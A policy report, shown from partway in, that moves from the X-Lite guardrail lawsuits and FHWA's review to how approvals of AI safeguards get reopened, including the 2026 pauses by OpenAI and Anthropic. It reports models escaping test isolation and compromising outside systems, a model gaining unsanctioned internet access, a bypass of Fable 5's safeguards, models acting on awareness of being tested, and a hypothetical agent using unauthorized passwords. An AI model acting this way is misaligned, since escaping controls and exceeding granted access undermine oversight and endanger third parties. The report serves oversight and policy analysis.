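| November 1, 2016 | Interstate 75, Tennessee | Driver's door | Driver killed |
| Late 2016 | Interstate 66, Virginia | Not reported | Driver killed |
| April 29, 2017 | Interstate 26, South Carolina | Not reported | Passenger killed |
| June 30, 2017 | Interstate 40, Tennessee | Not reported | Driver lost part of a leg |

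These crashes killed seven people. NBC Washington also counted "at least seven" deaths, but Yano's *After 11 Deaths, Guardrail Manufacturer Sued for Negligence* put the number at 11.

### Hannah Eimers

Hannah Eimers, the driver who died on November 1, was 17. Her Volvo left the interstate, turned clockwise and slid into the terminal driver's door first. The evidence in the later lawsuit included a Tennessee transportation department memo about the X-Lite dated October 26, six days before she died.

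Her father, Stephen Eimers, petitioned states across the country to remove the X-Lite, according to the law firm Walter Clark. He also called on FHWA to issue a national recall and sued Lindsay.

The lawsuit produced engineering evidence that FHWA did not discuss in its review. In *Eimers v. Valmont Industries, Inc*, a ruling on what the jury could hear, McDonough (2021) summarizes the testimony of Kevin Schrum, who had earlier compared the ET-Plus with the ET-2000. Schrum argued that the X-Lite's rails touch only intermittently as they slide, so the friction is unreliable. From Lindsay's crash tests, he calculated that the terminal resisted a vehicle with an average force of about 5,500 pounds. Over 37.5 feet of telescoping rail, that would absorb about 280 kilojoules, a little over a third of the energy of the standard test pickup. A vehicle that used up the telescoping rail would then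 hit the stiff end of the ordinary guardrail.

Lindsay replied that the crash tests were a better guide than Schrum's arithmetic, and that half of the tests Schrum used were of prototypes. The judge let Schrum testify, noting that he had used every test for which Lindsay had supplied the measurements he needed.

Lindsay also denied making the terminal that killed Eimers. Another company, Formet, had sold the same design under license until 2013, and the wrecked unit lacked a small triangular notch that Lindsay had added that year. But the contractor's records were evidence that Lindsay had made it. The contractor bought 80 Formet units in early 2013 and 488 Lindsay units in the second half of 2014, and it installed this one in December 2014. Five years after the crash, the two sides still disagreed about who had made it.

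Lindsay hired a pathologist who was prepared to testify that Eimers would have suffered serious and perhaps fatal injuries even if the rail had not entered the car. McDonough excluded that opinion because the pathologist had not analyzed the forces in the crash. The case went to trial, but the parties settled before a verdict and did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guardrail Maker Lindsay Settles Highway Fatality Lawsuit* (2022).

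### FHWA's review of May 2017

FHWA had meanwhile done its own review after receiving a request to re-examine the X-Lite's letter. Alicandri (2017) describes three steps in *Information on Guardrail Terminals*, a memo to the agency's field offices.

An FHWA expert who had not worked on the original application reviewed the file. The expert confirmed that the laboratory had followed Report 350 and found "no notable concerns" with the test report. FHWA had ordered new crash tests for the ET-Plus but did not order any in this case.

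The agency then looked at preliminary results from its pilot study, which had covered more than 200 crashes involving terminals. Alicandri wrote that the share of crashes that caused death or serious injury did not "lead to any conclusions that any of the devices" were unsafe.

Finally, FHWA asked every state about the X-Lite. About 14,000 units were on state roads in 29 states, more than 80% of them in seven states. Six states (Arizona, Georgia, Missouri, Oregon, Tennessee and Virginia) had taken the device off their approved lists. Those that gave a reason said they were moving to hardware that met MASH. Three states had concerns about the X-Lite, including its quality and how hard it was to build.

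The second step is the weakest. The pilot's final report, which FHWA published in 2021, warns against using these data to judge terminals and says that even calculating a percentage of fatal crashes for one type is "misleading".

The data could not show whether a device was safe or unsafe. Alicandri's sentence is therefore literally true, but the memo would probably have reassured a state official who read it. X-Lites made up 109 of the 506 eligible crashes by the end of the pilot. If their share was the same in the first 200, FHWA had data on about 43 X-Lite crashes. Even if only two of those had been severe, the true rate of severe crashes could have been anywhere from under 1% to about 16%. The pilot also left out side impacts, so a crash like Eimers's would not have counted.

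In the memo, FHWA said that the pilot results do not replace the states' own experience, and it asked states to report any problems. The agency had already posted a letter from Tennessee on its website for other states to read.

### Whether six deaths in a year were too many

The families' evidence had the opposite gap, because it included deaths but not the number of times cars had hit an X-Lite. The National Academies committee's figures imply about nine deaths per 1,000 police-reported crashes into terminals of all kinds. If cars hit each of the 14,000 X-Lites once every ten years and the police recorded every hit, there would be 1,400 crashes a year and, at that average rate, about 13 deaths. If cars hit each one only once every 50 years, there would be about 2.5 deaths a year.

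Six known deaths in 2016 could therefore mean that the X-Lite was safer than average or more than twice as dangerous, depending on how often it was hit, which nobody had measured. There may also have been X-Lite deaths that no lawyer or journalist heard about.

The stronger evidence against the X-Lite was that people died when the rail entered the car, which a terminal is meant to prevent. A rail through the dashboard is hard to explain by the severity of the crash alone. But the ET-Plus crash study had found that rails also entered cars that hit competing terminals, so these deaths justified an investigation but didn't show that the X-Lite was worse.

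### What starts a review, and who has to prove what

Persistent outsiders did much to start the X-Lite review. Lawyers for the families met FHWA's leaders in April 2017, with Senate staff present, and the agency sent its questions to the states that month. Yet a Missouri engineer had sent FHWA photographs of the exit-ramp crash a year earlier. Federal investigators inspected the scene within weeks but did not publish their report until August 2018, 15 months after the review.

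The review could have started sooner if FHWA had committed in advance to reviewing any terminal model that allowed the rail to enter two cars in the same state within a year. Tennessee had its second such crash on July 2, 2016, three days after the first and four months before Eimers died. The rule would have worked only if someone had recorded how each car was damaged, and it would probably have triggered reviews of some of the X-Lite's competitors too.

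The outcome of a review often depends on who has to prove their case. FHWA kept the X-Lite's letter in force unless the evidence showed a problem, and with so little data, the device was almost certain to keep it. Nebraska, by contrast, delisted the X-Lite in February 2018 because the state felt there were enough questions about it elsewhere. It also decided to remove the only four it had, all on one bridge, although it had "no negative experiences" with them, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

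Nebraska's approach is easier to defend for a buyer than it would be for a regulator, because a state that stops buying one terminal can buy another and does not have to find anyone at fault. However, one state's delisting can lead to others. Nebraska acted because of doubts in other states, and its decision then gave those states another reason for doubt without adding any evidence about the terminal.

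### The old test, the new test or the road

FHWA first checked whether the X-Lite had really passed Report 350. That check could have exposed a fraudulent or careless test, but not a weakness in conditions the test leaves out. The two sides' experts put the Volvo's speed at 64 to 70 mph, and the car hit the terminal side-on. Report 350's tests are run at about 62 mph and include no side impacts, so by that standard the terminal had not failed.

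It would have been more relevant to judge the X-Lite by its performance on the road, but no state had adequate records of that. The states that delisted it and gave a reason cited MASH, the newer crash-test standard, instead. This let a state drop every older terminal at once without accusing Lindsay of anything. The X-Lite had passed only Report 350, so states were due to stop installing it in mid-2018 anyway.

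MASH may not have removed the underlying problem, if there was one. Lindsay's newer terminal, the MAX-Tension, also telescopes, and it passed the MASH tests, which do not specifically cover side impacts either. If telescoping itself is unreliable in side impacts, a state could have replaced one terminal with another that has the same weakness.

### Units already in the ground

When a state delists a terminal, crews stop installing it, but those already in place can stay there for 20 to 30 years. Even if FHWA had withdrawn its letter, the states would have had to decide what to do with these terminals, because they own them. According to NBC Washington, at least ten states were replacing their X-Lites, but policies varied widely.

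| State | X-Lites on the road | What the state decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 4 | Remove all of them |
| Virginia | Fewer than 500 on roads with limits of 55 mph or more | Replace those |
| Texas | About 4,200 | Replace them over several years, along with other outdated hardware |
| Maryland | More than 900 | Leave them for the time being |
| West Virginia | More than 900 | Leave them for the time being |

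Virginia had recorded three crashes in which an X-Lite pierced a car, one of them fatal. Its policy of replacing units on fast roads makes sense, because a car has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy at 55 mph as at 35. But the Missouri driver died on an exit ramp with a 35 mph limit. Cars often leave a highway faster than the ramp's limit, so the limit is an imperfect guide to how hard they will hit.

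Leaving the units in place until they need replacing means a dangerous one may be removed only after a fatal crash, because terminals mostly need replacing when a car has hit them.

### Removing early or waiting

Removing the X-Lites would have been fairly cheap. Trinity settled with a group of claimants led by Jackson County, Missouri, over the ET-Plus. For each old unit on the claimants' roads, it agreed to provide a new terminal worth $2,000 and pay $1,700, according to Stueve Siegel's *$56 Million Settlement Reached in Trinity Guardrail Litigation*. At the same $3,700 per unit, replacing all 14,000 X-Lites would have cost about $52 million. The settlement also set aside $2.5 million to find the old units, or about $250 for each of the estimated 10,000. A good inventory would have made most of that spending unnecessary.

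Suppose the states are willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death, and the X-Lites would last another 15 years. Replacing them would be worth the money if it prevented about five deaths in that time. At six deaths a year there would be 90, so the new terminals would need to prevent only about 6% of them. That rate probably overstates the case for removal, since people noticed the X-Lite because 2016 was a bad year. At two deaths a year, the new terminals would have to prevent about 17%.

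These figures support early removal only if the replacement is safer, and in 2017 there was little evidence on whether it was. The MASH terminals were new, and even by the end of the pilot, agencies had documented only 37 crashes into them. Crews also make mistakes when they install an unfamiliar model, and they work beside traffic. If the new terminals had proved no safer, the states would have spent $52 million that could have gone to replacing old blunt ends.

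Lindsay stood to benefit from waiting, but it also had a fair point. It said the X-Lite had passed its tests and reduced injuries, and that speed, angle, installation and maintenance all affect the outcome of a crash. A company has less reason to invest in a better product if it can lose its market because of a few terrible crashes, with no comparison to its rivals.

On balance, the evidence in early 2017 was enough for states to stop buying the X-Lite. They had other terminals to choose from and could have resumed buying it if better data had shown it was safe, but they could not undo a death. The evidence also justified starting to remove units from the places where cars hit them hardest, though the case for removing every unit at once was weaker.

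A gradual replacement could also have produced the missing evidence. Texas expected its program to take years. If it had chosen at random which half of its 4,200 units to replace first, and cars hit each unit once every ten years, each type would have been hit about 210 times a year. Texas would have reached the 590 crashes per type needed for a sound comparison in just under three years. If cars hit each unit only once every 50 years, that would have taken 14 years, too long to be useful.

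### Lawsuits and federal oversight in 2026

Litigation over the X-Lite was still under way in 2026. Lindsay Corporation's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, lists a number of injury lawsuits and three larger cases about fraud or defective design.

The larger cases began in 2019, when a private individual filed a federal fraud suit against Lindsay on behalf of the United States and 12 states, much as Harman had done against Trinity. The Justice Department investigated and in September 2023 asked the court to dismiss the case because the claims "lack merit." The court did so the next month. The same individual then sued on behalf of Tennessee and California, but both states declined to take part. The Justice Department's conclusion is good evidence that Lindsay did not defraud the federal government, but it does not show whether the X-Lite was a good terminal. Trinity's victory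 on appeal left the same question open for the ET-Plus.

Missouri's highway commission has been suing Lindsay since June 2020 to recover the cost of removing the state's X-Lites. It is seeking $4.8 million, among other costs, and alleges that Lindsay "concealed or misrepresented the results of testing," according to Insurance Journal's *Guardrail Company Accused of Negligence, Fraud in Missouri Lawsuit* (2020). Lindsay says it has good defenses and does not expect to lose any of the three cases. A state that removes hardware early may therefore wait years to learn whether the manufacturer will have to pay.

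The federal system that approved the X-Lite has only partly changed. GAO made five recommendations in 2016, and FHWA had carried out two by 2018. It made sure every state had a written crash-test policy, which nine states still had to write, and it began reporting on the move to MASH. The other three recommendations were still open in April 2026.

| Recommendation | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|
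| Separate the people who design a device from those who test it | FHWA was reviewing draft guidance |
| Have a third party verify crash-test results | FHWA was waiting for a revision of MASH |
| Support more research on how hardware performs in use | FHWA was reviewing a final report and planned no further research |

FHWA still issues eligibility letters and plans to add the guidance on separating designers from testers to that process. The last recommendation matters most for reopening an approval, because with better field data FHWA could have determined in 2017 whether the X-Lite was unusual. Without new federal research, the states will have to supply that data, and some told FHWA they were considering their own field evaluations.

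## How approvals of AI safeguards are reopened

FHWA left the X-Lite's letter in force because nobody could show that the terminal was worse than its rivals. An AI developer that hears of a failing filter has better records and can act within hours, but it usually decides for itself whether to re-examine it. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back several times in 2026, almost always before the public could use them. The rules for reopening an approval after release are less definite than those for granting one.

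### Which rules name field failures

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the clearest duty to reassess. A developer that has signed it sends the AI Office a model report before release, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, and changes in what the model can do or how people use it. Reports on the most capable models are also due for an update every six months.

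OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies this duty to the company's models in the EU. Its examples of reasons to update are further training that changes a model's capabilities, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident. The list does not mention near misses, but it is not meant to be complete.

OpenAI can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. That exemption makes sense for judging how dangerous a model is, but not for judging its safeguards, because attackers can learn to get past the filter in those six months even if the model stays the same.

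California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each framework must list the criteria that trigger an update, but the developer chooses them. OpenAI's criteria include new laws, new capabilities and "other incidents affecting the industry." The law requires a public report for each new or substantially modified model, but not for a failure in an existing one.

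Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires it to publish an extra analysis between its regular risk reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analyzed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. A broken filter meets neither condition, so it would come up in the next scheduled report, which must discuss how well the safeguards work.

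Anthropic does learn from misuse between reports. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) drew on a year of observed misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. State media outlets and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts, and the company gathered its scattered rules on such networks into one section. But this yearly update only revised what users may do and did not review whether the filters had worked.

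The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provided for updating a model's safety case after release through red-teaming and revised threat assessments. Red-teaming can uncover a weakness before anyone exploits it, but like other tests, it may miss weaknesses that appear only in use.

| Rule or policy | Regular review | Does a failure in use trigger a review? | Does a new capability or model? |
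|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Every six months, for the most capable models | Yes, and so can a near miss | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yearly, for the framework | Only if the developer's own criteria include it | Yes, for a new or substantially modified model |
| OpenAI's framework | Every six months, for the most capable models | Yes, if the incident is serious | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | Every three to six months | Not between scheduled reports | Yes |

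### The burden of proof changes at release

Before release, the developer has to justify putting the model on the market. After release, that justification stands until the developer sees reasonable grounds to doubt it. A concern that would have delayed the release may therefore be too weak to reopen the approval later.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that the model had done so. A similarly cautious rule for safeguards would presume that a released filter has failed whenever OpenAI cannot rule that out, but the company's framework has no such rule. It would be hard to apply in practice, since anyone could force a review by posting an unverified claim to have beaten the filter. A compromise is to require the developer to check any credible claim within a few days, without assuming it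 is true.

The reviewer also needs to know which standard to apply, and AI standards change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. The first dropped a promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did, and turned the more ambitious measures into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. That is reasonable, but it means a review can just as easily lower the standard as improve the safeguard.

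About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes," so a reviewer could correctly report that Anthropic had followed every step even if one of its filters had stopped working.

Older models can also drop out of regular review. The six-month rule covers only a developer's most capable models, though businesses may keep using an older one for years. Anthropic's risk reports are better here because they cover every model publicly available on the assessment date.

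### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's decisions began with a failure in one of its own tests. The company had reduced some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. It said they also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

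OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives that incident as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The other was early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had also paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

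Further tests confirmed Astra's rating on September 1. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "Critical" model needs adequate safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Its capability alone triggers this requirement, even if nobody outside OpenAI has used the model or been harmed by it.

Work stopped again on September 20 after a different failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict,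 so the arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

In November, OpenAI described reviewing a model in two stages, once before staff use it and again before public release. These reviews give the company two fixed occasions to reconsider earlier evidence, but both come before the public has the model.

Anthropic announced its main decisions on November 30, and news reports partly conflated them. One was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and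 security work, on top of dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

The other decision, to pause the general release of new frontier models, was about safeguards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

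| Date in 2026 | Decision | Prompted by | Was the model already on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | Amazon researchers bypass its safeguards, and the US government imposes export controls | Yes |
| August 18 | OpenAI strengthens safeguards, with its largest training run paused | A breakout during an internal test, and early signs of greater hacking ability | No |
| September 1 | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra | Capability tests | No |
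| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models | A research model gains limited internet access | No |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Its judgment that its misuse filters fall short | No |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model | No incident | No |

Only the withdrawal of Fable 5 took a product away from customers, and it followed government action. Anthropic's later pause was like a state's decision to stop installing a guardrail terminal but leave existing ones in place. Filters too weak for the next model could still be adequate for a less capable one. But outsiders cannot judge this from Amodei's explanation, because he did not define the standard or say how far the filters fell short of it.

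Pausing before anyone has been hurt is a good sign, since waiting for a failure in the field would be too late. Anthropic (2026) points out that its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom also lets it decide when to resume.

### Stating in advance what would defeat a safety case

A developer is less likely to explain away bad news if it has already written down what would count as bad news. Safety engineers call an observation that would undermine a safety case a "defeater". The EU code similarly requires a model report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's framework contains the same commitment but no specific promise to publish those conditions.

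Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close in form to a safety case. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. This claim rests partly on Anthropic's own assessment of how its models behave. The report also lists limitations, including that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe."

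A limitation of this kind becomes a defeat condition once somebody attaches a number and a consequence to it. For example, Anthropic could write that it will stop relying on its behavioral assessment if models treat more than 30% of the audited situations as tests and act on that belief. It later reported 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Without a limit set in advance, readers have to rely on the company's opinion, given after it has seen the result, about whether that figure is too high.

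Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that handles office work for businesses, in 500,000 sessions a week. The agent must not use passwords that nobody gave it. A complete defeat condition could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent uses an unauthorized password in at most one session in 100,000 |
| Monitored quantity | Confirmed cases per week, from an automated search of every session |
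| Threshold | 12 cases in a week |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the twelfth case |
| Action | The agent loses access to shared files and saved passwords, unless a review has shown that the claim still holds |

If the true rate is exactly at the claimed limit, the developer should find about five cases a week. If the cases are independent, chance alone would then produce twelve or more in about one week in 180. If the true rate were three times the limit, each week would have an 82% chance of reaching the threshold of twelve. At twice the limit, the count would have a 30% chance of reaching it in any one week and a 76% chance of doing so at least once in four weeks.

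The action matters most because it happens unless somebody proves it unnecessary. FHWA's review of the X-Lite had the opposite default, so missing data made the terminal more likely to be kept. Here the developer would lose a useful feature after three days if data were missing, which gives it a reason to investigate quickly.

The review could still clear the agent, for example if eight of the 12 cases came from one customer who had authorized the password in a message that the search missed. But the developer should not be able to change the claim to one session in 40,000 and carry on.

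The search also needs a defeat condition. If its software stops recognizing unauthorized passwords, the weekly count falls to zero and the safety case wrongly appears stronger. Staff could plant 50 known cases a week in test accounts and disregard the count if the search finds fewer than 45.

Publishing the threshold for a misuse filter could help attackers stay below it, so the developer might have to file it with a regulator instead. A more basic problem is that people can write defeat conditions only for failures they have imagined. For example, nobody at Anthropic would have set a weekly limit on false tips to the police. So a safety case also needs a general condition, such as any harm to an outsider that the case did not consider, and someone will have to judge when it applies.

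### Patch, restrict, roll back or withdraw

A patch changes the safeguard while the product stays in use. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for handling jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, starts with a report from the company's monitors or from an outsider paid for finding a jailbreak. Engineers then retrain the filter and test it on newly discovered attacks and realistic cases. If they cannot patch it immediately, they adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its limits.

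Every patch creates a safeguard that nobody has used before. The developer has to check that it stops the attack that prompted the patch, that it still stops the attacks its predecessor stopped, and that it does not block many more harmless requests. Fable 5's new classifier was very good at stopping the attack that prompted it, but it blocked more harmless requests than its predecessor. If a developer patches a filter every week and each patch has a 2% chance of opening a serious new hole, the chance of at least one in a year is 65%.

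Fully retesting every patch would reduce that risk but leave the known hole open for longer. Automated attacks may ease this conflict because they could test a new filter before release, while bounty hunters take weeks or months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters from April 20 to September 11, 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined could, and marked the goal as completed on October 6. But if engineers keep adjusting a filter until this particular system fails to break it, the filter may become better at stopping the system than at stopping people.

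Restricting access is often the safest first step, because it removes an ability instead of adding untested software. The office agent in the example loses its saved passwords but can still draft letters. But some customers will have built their work around the saved passwords, and may give them to the agent in less secure ways.

Restoring the feature takes longer than removing it. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired agent uses unauthorized passwords in fewer than one session in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 sessions without a case. Collecting them takes six weeks if a tenth of its customers get the repaired version. Replaying the 12 original sessions could show within a day whether the known cause was gone, but not whether the repair had created a new one.

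A rollback restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Unlike a patch, the old version has a record in use. But it lacks any security fixes made since, and attackers have had longer to study it. A developer that wants to rely on rollback has to keep the old version running and periodically retest it against current attacks.

Withdrawing a product stops the failure completely if the developer controls every copy. It also takes the product from all its legitimate users, some of whom may turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards. These drawbacks are a reason to prefer a narrower remedy when one works, but they don't justify keeping a dangerous system on sale while engineers look for one.

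### A recall that needed a second look

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but it can investigate defects afterwards and order a recall. It can also open a "recall query" to check whether a recall reached all the affected vehicles and whether the remedy worked.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, citing crashes in cars that had received the update and preliminary results from its own tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

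A recall can reach nearly every car and still achieve little. If an update reaches 99% of cars but prevents only a tenth of the crashes caused by a defect, about 90% of those crashes will still happen. A repair that reaches 60% of cars and prevents four-fifths of such crashes in them would leave 52%. AI developers can usually update every copy on their servers, so they only need to find out whether the remedy works.

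NHTSA's procedure would transfer well to AI. Some weeks after a patch, somebody other than its designers would test the patched system and compare the failure rates before and after the patch. For the office agent, they would compare the weekly counts of unauthorized passwords, using the same search software for both periods. If the software changed, a drop might only mean that the new software was missing more cases.

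The comparison with car recalls is weaker on timing, because NHTSA opened its query four months after the recall, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. A patch against deliberate misuse also becomes less effective as people find ways around it, which doesn't happen with most car repairs. Autopilot is a partial exception, since some drivers hung weights on the steering wheel so that the system would register hands on it. One check after a month might be enough to find a filter's accidental failures, but finding misuse requires repeated checks.

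### Who should have the power to reopen

When a safeguard fails, its developer is best placed to act first, because it holds the logs, knows how the safeguard works and can restrict it the same night. An outside body would have to learn of the problem, obtain the data and hire people who understood it, and the model could be retired before that body reached a formal decision.

A government body may also act crudely. The United States used export controls against Fable 5, which got the safeguards fixed. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign countries, and they are a poor way to decide how good a filter has to be. An official with broad power to withdraw models could also use it against a company for political reasons.

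Leaving the decision to developers is a problem because they profit from keeping their products on sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. The company has since raised $81 billion on the stock market. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced its delays, so investors do not always punish caution. But it is easier to persuade investors to accept a delay to a future model than the withdrawal of a product that is earning money.

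In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests of the risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail. A government that could only block new models would have no say once a safeguard failed in use. In November he suggested that a federal center could determine when a pause in training was warranted.

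Companies might also defend themselves in court by arguing that an outside body had found their safeguards adequate. Amodei rejects this defense and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every rule. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that they should remain liable. He considers liability vital but insufficient, because companies' incentives are not aligned with the public's. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and a verdict or settlement may reveal little about whether the product was safe, as the Harman and Lindsay cases show.

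The two positions can be reconciled. A developer could keep the power to restrict a system immediately, while an outside body held the system's defeat conditions and could order a review if the developer ignored one. The outside body would need access to the counts, and the ability to run its own tests before the developer lifted a restriction. It would not need to approve every model in advance, just as NHTSA does not approve every car in advance.

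The European Commission already has part of the power to reopen approvals. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. Before it can ask for a risk to be reduced, however, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern," so the regulator bears the burden of proof after release.
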